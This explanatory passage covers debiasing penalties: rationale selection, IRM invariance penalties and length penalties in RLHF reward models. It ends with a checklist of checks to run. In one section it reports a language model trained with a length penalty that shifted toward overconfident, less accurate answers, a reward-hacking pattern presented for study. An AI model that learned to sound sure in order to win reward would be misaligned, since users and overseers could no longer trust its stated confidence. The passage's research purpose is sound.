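A penalty can target the right proxy and still be too strong. In *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) study models that first select a small part of a text, such as a tenth of the words in a beer review, and then predict the label from that selection alone. The selection may contain the determinant, a proxy or irrelevant words, which they call noise. The usual objective rewards selections that predict the label well, and a penalty discourages selecting proxies.

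The argument is qualitative, but some invented numbers make it easier to follow. Suppose the loss is the prediction loss plus the penalty times its strength.

| Selected words | Prediction loss | Penalty | Total at strength 0.1 | Total at strength 0.4 | Total at strength 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determinant | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 1.2 |
| Proxy | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 10.3 |
| Noise | 0.7 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.7 |

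At penalty strength 0.1, the proxy still has a lower total than noise, so a model that starts with noise may move to the proxy and get stuck there. At 0.4, the proxy and noise have the same total, and only the determinant has a lower one. Above 5, noise has the lowest total. Somewhat below 5, a model that starts with the proxy improves almost as much by moving to noise as by moving to the determinant.

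The invariance penalty from IRM can penalize the feature that determines the label while leaving noise unpenalized. A model that outputs zero for every input has a gradient of exactly zero in every environment, so its penalty is zero. A model that uses the feature that determines the label will usually have a small penalty, because in a finite sample its best scale differs slightly between environments.

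Liu and colleagues compared the words each method selected with the words people had marked as the basis for the label. They used three beer-review tasks, each with three selection sizes. A method with an invariance penalty overlapped less with the human choices than the unpenalised method in all nine comparisons, and a method with a different penalty overlapped less in eight. On the appearance task, when the methods selected a tenth of the words, the overlap scores were 60.0 without a penalty, 36.2 with the invariance penalty and 54.6 with the other penalty.

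This is only moderate evidence that the penalties were too strong. The scores for the penalised methods came from earlier work, which may have used a different setup, and the penalties may have other flaws. In a comparison using the language model BERT, where some scores also came from earlier work, the invariance penalty beat the unpenalised method on both tasks.

Their alternative is to remove the selected words and measure how much the prediction from the remaining text changes. Removing noise or a proxy should change nothing as long as the determinant remains, so both score zero with no penalty strength to tune. But this fails if the proxy is perfect. If colour always matches the digit, removing the shape of a red 3 leaves a colour that still gives the label. The prediction doesn't change, so the shape also scores zero, even though it is the determinant.

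### Length penalties in reward models

Length is a hard case because either padding or a needed explanation can make an answer long. Many developers penalise length directly. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a method for removing length bias but acknowledges that people often prefer detailed answers, and sometimes ask for them, so the ideal correlation between reward and length may not be zero.

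Fein and colleagues looked for overcorrection of length bias with grade-school maths problems. For each problem they had a short correct answer, a wrong answer and a padded version of the correct one, with average lengths of 171, 184 and 477 words. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not it is padded. An older reward model favoured the padded answers. Several newer models, trained on data curated to remove the preference for length, chose the correct answer less often when it was padded. The padding added no information, so the results show that a preference for brevity can outweigh correctness, but not how the models treat useful detail.

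Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, measured the effect on a language model trained with such a penalty. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning, with a reward of

$$\tilde R = R_{\mathrm{RM}} - \lambda\,\frac{n_{\mathrm{tok}}}{100},$$

where $R_{\mathrm{RM}}$ is the reward model's score and $n_{\mathrm{tok}}$ is the answer's length in tokens, or pieces of words. They set $\lambda$ to 0, 4 or 8 and repeated each setting four times. The table compares the two extremes.

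| Measure | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence as a sign of correctness | 0.72 | 0.65 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who tested only those would have concluded that the length penalty worked. When the model was trained without the penalty, its trivia accuracy and confidence didn't change, which suggests the penalty was the cause. Lamparth and colleagues think the training pressure moved from length to confidence. Expressing doubt takes words, and reward models tend to favour answers that sound sure. The experiment used one small model and one reward model, and it doesn't separate the effect of losing useful detail from that of overconfidence.

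Testing the reward model by itself can miss such damage. Lamparth and colleagues applied a published length correction to five reward models. Across all answers to a set of general prompts, the average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But reward models are used to compare answers to the same prompt, and within a prompt all four of the newer models favoured shorter answers after the correction. For three of them, this correlation was further from zero than before. On maths problems, the accuracy of the answers that one corrected model picked as best fell by 3.6 points.

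A general proof shows that a reward model's scores on a fixed test set cannot distinguish a correction that works from one that removes something valuable or shifts the pressure to another proxy, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in the set. The outcome also depends on the language model that trains on the reward, so the developer has to examine what that model writes after training.

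### Checks to run before and after

Before applying a penalty:

- Change the feature in about 50 inputs and ask someone who knows the task to label them again. If no label changes, the true rate of change is probably below 6%, and removing the feature should be fairly safe. If many change, the model needs the feature, and more examples of its rare combinations are a better remedy than erasure.
- Count the conflicting examples in the validation data. With 100 of them and an accuracy near 80%, the estimate can be off by about eight points in either direction.
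- For a two-stage method, read a random sample of the first model's errors. If most are mislabelled or simply difficult, giving them extra weight will probably do harm.
- Include a strength of exactly zero among the settings to try.

After applying it:

- Run the same method on a classifier that never had the chance to use the proxy. This is a sanity check that Kumar and colleagues recommend, and a sound method should leave such a classifier nearly unchanged.
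- Compare accuracy before and after on ordinary and conflicting examples separately. If both fall, the method has probably damaged the determinant.
- Repeat the comparison at several strengths, and again for each new model, since a strength that suits one model can ruin another.
- For a reward model, train or select answers with the corrected scores and inspect the results. Lamparth and colleagues advise doing this with at least two different language models and tracking at least length, confidence and the tendency to agree with the user, along with correctness.
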